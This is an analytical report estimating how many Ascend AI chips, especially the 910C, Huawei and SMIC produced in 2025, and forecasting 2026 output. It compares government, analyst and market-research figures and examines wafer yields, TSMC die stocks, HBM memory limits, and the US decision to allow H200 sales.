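Such a jump was conceivable because SMIC already had most of the machines it needed. It had stockpiled enough Dutch lithography equipment for 85,000 wafers a month across SN2 and a neighbouring plant for older chips. But it lacked American tools for etching, depositing thin layers of material, and inspecting and measuring the wafers. The shortage of inspection and measuring tools also held down the yield by making it harder for engineers to find and fix flaws.

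CSIS's sources said that SMIC got the missing tools from inside China. Two other chip companies, SiEn and Pensun, had legally bought American equipment after telling the sellers that they had no ties to Huawei and would use it only for less advanced chips. They had too few customers to use all the equipment. Together with a Huawei plant in Dongguan, they transferred equipment to SN2 in a deal negotiated in late 2024 and completed in early 2025. Floor space then became the main limit. SMIC had planned to split the 85,000 wafers evenly between the two plants, which would give SN2 only about 42,500, so the target of 50,000 required either a tighter layout or some production next door.

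With CSIS's 80 dies per wafer and 75 percent packaging yield, doubling the yield of dies doubles the output:

| Yield of dies | Working dies per wafer | Finished 910Cs per wafer | Most 910Cs a month from 20,000 wafers | Most 910Cs a month from 50,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 6 | 120,000 | 300,000 |
| 40% | 32 | 12 | 240,000 | 600,000 |

SMIC had no prospect of reaching these monthly maximums, which would have required enough memory for every chip and no other use for the wafers. Huawei also needed SMIC's 7-nanometre line for its phones, laptops and network equipment, and SMIC had other customers. CSIS expected the yield to rise well above 20 percent as the new tools came into use and SMIC's engineers gained experience from larger volumes. It doubted that SMIC would match TSMC's best results, achieved with extreme ultraviolet machines.

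The Sophgo orders gave Huawei dies that would otherwise have taken up much of SMIC's capacity. At 16 working dies per wafer, SMIC would have needed 125,000 wafers to make 2 million dies and about 181,000 to make 2.9 million. At the early 2025 rate, that is six to nine months of its entire 7-nanometre output, leaving none for phone chips. Huawei could therefore begin mass shipments of the 910C in the spring of 2025 even if SMIC's yield was as low as CSIS's sources believed.

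## How many chips Huawei made and shipped in 2025

Huawei does not publish production or sales figures for its Ascend chips, so every total for 2025 comes from a leaked plan, an official assessment or an outside estimate. The later estimates put the total for all Ascend chips at about 800,000, but differ by a factor of two on how many of those were 910Cs.

### Evidence of deliveries

In a 30 September 2025 story, carried by Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, Bloomberg named Alibaba and Tencent among Huawei's major customers. Both had used Huawei's best chips mostly for inference. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, Huawei had told customers earlier in the year that it could sell them 200,000 910Cs by the end of December, and it was keeping about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly for some state-linked projects. If so, Huawei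 reserved about a third of the year's 910Cs for those uses.

910Cs were running by June 2025, when Zuo and colleagues tested 256 of them in one of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems, each of which links 384 of the chips. TechInsights had obtained a 910C by late August, so at least a few had left Huawei by then. In September 2026 Huawei said that more than 1,000 910C "supernodes", its name for such systems, were in place, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). At 384 chips each, that would be at least 384,000 910Cs, but the figure relies on Huawei's own claim and includes systems installed in 2026.

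Reuters described a plan to start mass deliveries as early as May 2025, but no published account appears to report that they started that month. On 18 May the chip was still expected to go on sale in China "soon", according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Bloomberg reported that Huawei had struggled to ship 910Cs for much of 2025 and had improved output meaningfully over the summer. Huawei may well have shipped some chips in May, but it probably shipped most of the year's volume later.

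### The figures for 2025

The US government gave the lowest figure. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 12 June 2025 that Huawei's production capacity for Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. He expected most or all of the chips to go to companies in China. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that he also warned against "a false sense of security" because China was catching up quickly.

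In September, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues forecast four times as many, or about 800,000, in another SemiAnalysis study, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025). After the year ended, the market research firm IDC estimated almost the same total, according to data seen by Reuters and reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI chip sales, also estimated about 800,000.

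| Date | Source | Method | What it counts | Figure for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Financial Times | Unnamed sources | Huawei's production plan | 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs |
| May 2025 | Mizuho Securities, via TechNode | Analyst's forecast | Shipments of the 910A, 910B and 910C | 700,000 |
| June 2025 | Kessler | US government assessment, basis unpublished | Production capacity for Ascends | At or below 200,000 |
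| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | Model of die and memory supply | Ascend shipments, with dies from TSMC and SMIC | 805,000, of which 653,000 910Cs |
| September 2025 | Bloomberg | Unnamed sources | 910C output, including dies already in stock | About 300,000 910Cs |
| April 2026 | IDC, via Khaleej Times | Market data | Huawei AI chips shipped in China | About 812,000 |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | Synthesis of other analysts' estimates | Ascends produced | About 800,000, of which about 600,000 910Cs |

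The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Huawei could ship more chips in a year than it had the capacity to make by drawing on its very large stock of TSMC dies. Also, only some of the figures are for the 910C alone. IDC's figure covers all of Huawei's AI chips sold in China, and Reuters reported it without a breakdown by model.

The Financial Times' figure may be low for a similar reason, if its sources counted only chips with SMIC dies, but this can't be confirmed from its figures. According to Epoch AI, the newspaper put 910B output in 2024 at 200,000, while most other estimates were between 400,000 and 450,000. Its numbers for both years are about half of most other estimates.

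### Can Kessler's figure be right?

The Commerce Department does not appear to have explained how it arrived at 200,000, and outside groups have offered their own interpretations of Kessler's figure. Epoch AI suggests the number may cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. The research firm Rhodium Group's July 2025 note, *Back to the Future*, compares the official 200,000 with outside projections of 700,000 or more that include the TSMC dies.

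In principle, Huawei could have shipped all the Ascend chips that Patel and colleagues estimate for 2024 and 2025 without using any dies from SMIC. The 805,000 chips they estimate for 2025 would contain about 1.46 million processor dies. Their 2024 estimates, about 450,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs, add another 550,000. Even if a quarter of all packages failed, Huawei would have used about 2.7 million dies over the two years, fewer than the roughly 2.9 million TSMC had made.

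SMIC could also plausibly have made 200,000 910Cs domestically. If yields were low, at six finished 910Cs per wafer, this would have taken about 33,000 wafers a year. That is 2,800 a month, or 14 percent of SMIC's 7-nanometre output in early 2025.

Patel and colleagues disputed even the narrow version of the 200,000 figure, calling it "significantly off the mark". They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though many of the dies would sit unused for lack of memory. Elsewhere in the same study, however, they estimated that Huawei's total 2025 output with unlimited memory would be 1.175 million chips, which is inconsistent with the almost 1.5 million implied by their die estimate.

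The figure of 200,000 is a plausible but disputed estimate of chips with new SMIC dies, but only about a quarter of all the Ascends that Huawei could deliver. Kessler's phrase, "Huawei Ascend chip production capacity", fits the first meaning somewhat better, but he did not tell the committee that he was leaving out the TSMC dies.

### How independent are the later estimates?

Three of the figures in the table are within 12,000 of one another, but they are not fully independent. Epoch AI did not do its own count for Huawei. It combined other analysts' estimates, and for the 910C it relied on SemiAnalysis because it thought SemiAnalysis gave far more detail and knew the industry better.

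IDC's number is more useful as a check. It came out after the year ended, while Patel and colleagues were forecasting with almost four months left. Reuters did not describe how IDC collected the data, so its sources may overlap with theirs. Still, IDC surveys the whole Chinese market and had no obvious need to model Huawei's supply chain. It counted about 4 million AI accelerator cards in that market in 2025, 2.2 million of them from Nvidia.

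Nvidia's estimate was higher. In a 2025 report to the US government, it estimated that Huawei would sell 1 million AI chips that year, according to The Wire China. Nvidia was seeking permission to sell in China at the time, so it had a clear incentive to make Huawei look strong. The report contained no new modelling and relied on SemiAnalysis, CSIS, Bernstein, Morgan Stanley and others, so it adds no new evidence.

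The number of 910Cs alone is much less certain. Bloomberg's sources put it at about 300,000 and said Huawei would use at most 1 million dies in 2025. Since each 910C uses two dies, that leaves up to 400,000 dies for 910Bs, which use one each, and gives a total of up to 700,000 chips. The investment research firm Bernstein also put the total at 700,000, split evenly between the two models, according to Epoch AI. Patel and colleagues' total is only 15 percent higher, but it implies nearly 50 percent more dies than the 1 million ceiling because more than four-fifths of the chips are 910Cs.

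Epoch AI reasonably prefers the more detailed estimate, but a detailed model can still have the wrong product mix. IDC's total supports the figure of 800,000 Ascends, but doesn't show whether there were 650,000 910Cs or 350,000. Nobody has published a count of 910Cs that could settle this.

### The memory limit

Each 910C needs eight 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM. The US government announced controls on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in those few weeks and 11.4 million in all. They count 13 million stacks including other suppliers and routes, which is enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

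They concluded that memory, and not SMIC, would limit Huawei's output. SMIC was on course for at least 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, and no more than 20,000 of those would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. (Their text has "per month", but 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies even if every one works, so they presumably mean per year.)

Even with a poor yield, Huawei could run out of HBM before it ran out of dies. If SMIC supplied Huawei with 20,000 wafers a month for a year and only 20 percent of the dies worked, Huawei would have 3.84 million good dies, enough for 1.92 million packages. Those packages would need 15.4 million stacks of HBM, more than China's stockpile. China could make very little HBM itself. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, the country's main maker of memory chips, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026.

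Beijing's negotiating position supports the same conclusion. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese officials in the 2025 trade talks asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines.

The argument is weaker for 2025. Patel and colleagues expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of that year, but their shipment figures imply that Huawei used about 5.8 million HBM stacks in 2025 and 2.2 million in 2024. That would leave about 5 million of the 13 million unused.

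Epoch AI does the accounting more fully in a 2026 study of Huawei's prospects. It assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks, since other Chinese chip designers wanted them too, and that one package in five fails and takes its memory with it:

- Huawei's share of the stockpile was 10.4 million stacks.
- Production in late 2024 and 2025 (about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs) used up 7.6 million of them, including those lost in failed packages.
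- The remaining 2.8 million would fill 350,000 packages, of which 280,000 would work.

On this account, memory was getting scarce by the end of 2025 but had not run out. Other reports from that autumn suggest that Huawei had other problems too. Bloomberg's sources blamed the shortage of 910Cs partly on the difficulty of joining two dies in one package, and called production yields underwhelming. In November the Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to put Huawei's orders first, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025). This suggests that SMIC had no capacity to spare. Memory looks like the main limit from 2026 on, when the TSMC dies and the foreign HBM were both due to run out, but packaging and SMIC's output probably also limited production in 2025.

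### Forecasts for 2026 and the H200 decision

In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved customers in China. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Reprieve for Nvidia’s H200 Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) cites an anonymous person familiar with the deliberations as saying US officials had concluded that Huawei could produce "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. The estimate added urgency to the case for letting Nvidia compete, and was far above every other forecast for the chip.

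| Date | Source | 910Cs in 2026 | What the forecast assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 250,000 to 300,000 | Chinese-made HBM only |
| September 2025 | Bloomberg's sources | About 600,000 | Huawei's plan, including dies in stock |
| 2025 | Nvidia's report, via The Wire China | More than 700,000 made by SMIC by the end of 2026 | Output reaches 50,000 a month |
| December 2025 | US officials, via Bloomberg | "A few million" | Not public |
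| 2026 | Epoch AI | 430,000, among 1.5 million Ascends | Leftover HBM stockpile plus smuggled HBM |

Most of these forecasts disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Patel and colleagues' range is roughly CXMT's 2 million stacks divided by the eight in each chip, and it leaves out any foreign memory that Huawei still had. Epoch AI's figure counts foreign memory instead. It adds the 280,000 chips that the leftover stockpile could supply to 150,000 from HBM smuggled in 2025, an estimate that Epoch AI calls highly speculative. Its model assigns Chinese-made HBM to a newer chip. Huawei's plan for 600,000 was a target, and Bloomberg judged that meeting it would be a technical breakthrough.

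The officials' figure of "a few million" is much harder to defend. Two million 910Cs would need 16 million stacks of HBM before any packaging losses. Patel and colleagues thought that Huawei could make over 5 million in 2026 if it had unlimited memory, so the officials may have been looking at how many dies SMIC could produce, though Bloomberg did not report how they reached the number. Even Nvidia forecast only a fraction of the officials' figure, in a report written to persuade the same government that Huawei was a threat.

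Bloomberg compared the new estimate with Kessler's figure of 200,000 chips for 2025, which made Huawei's progress look very rapid. But if Kessler counted only chips made with SMIC's dies, Huawei's actual starting point was several times higher than 200,000.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, challenged the estimate three days after the story. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, he pointed out that TechInsights had found TSMC dies and Korean memory in the 910C. With those sources cut off, he wrote, it was "far from clear" that China could make the chip at scale, "or even at all". He asked for a briefing by 15 January 2026 on the evidence behind the decision.

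Moolenaar was right that Huawei depends on foreign parts, and that dependence is the best reason to doubt a sudden jump to millions of chips. But his phrase "even at all" goes too far, because the CSIS study and Patel and colleagues both accept that SMIC can make the dies, and Huawei still had foreign memory to pair with them.

He also argued that total computing power matters more than the number of chips or the speed of one system. Chris McGuire, a former US official who helped design the chip controls, calculated that 800,000 910Cs in 2025 would have had 5.3 percent of the processing power of Nvidia's output that year, according to The Wire China. By that measure, the few hundred thousand 910Cs in dispute make little difference, though a few million would have.

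China had received no H200s by April 2026, according to Feith's testimony to a Senate committee, *AI and the American Dream* (2026). The first official confirmation that shipments had begun came at a hearing with Kessler on 14 July, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress.

### Output in 2026 and the move to the Ascend 950

No full count of Huawei's 2026 production exists yet. The Wire China reported that Epoch AI put Huawei's share of AI chips sold worldwide in the first quarter at 6 percent, or about half that after adjusting for performance. Epoch AI forecasts 1.5 million Ascends for the whole year, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects the same number. Fewer than a third would be 910Cs. Epoch AI expects 750,000 units of the Ascend 950PR, which went into mass production in the first quarter, and 320,000 of the 950DT, due at the end of the year.

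The 950's design suggests that Huawei worked around the same two shortages. Its two processor dies measure about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the 910C. If defects were random and equally common per unit of area, a 20 percent yield on the larger die would become about 38 percent on the smaller one. The 950PR also appears not to use HBM. Epoch AI thinks it uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory that CXMT already makes in quantity. The chip holds as much data as a 910C but reads it at half the speed, so Huawei intends it for processing prompts, the part of inference that depends least on memory speed. Huawei uses its scarce HBM in the 950DT.

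Huawei has produced more chips, but at its annual conference in September 2026 it admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. The company was still offering the 910C abroad that month, and Malaysia was considering it. Huawei scheduled its cloud service on Ascend 950 clusters to open in China on 30 September and in other countries on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).
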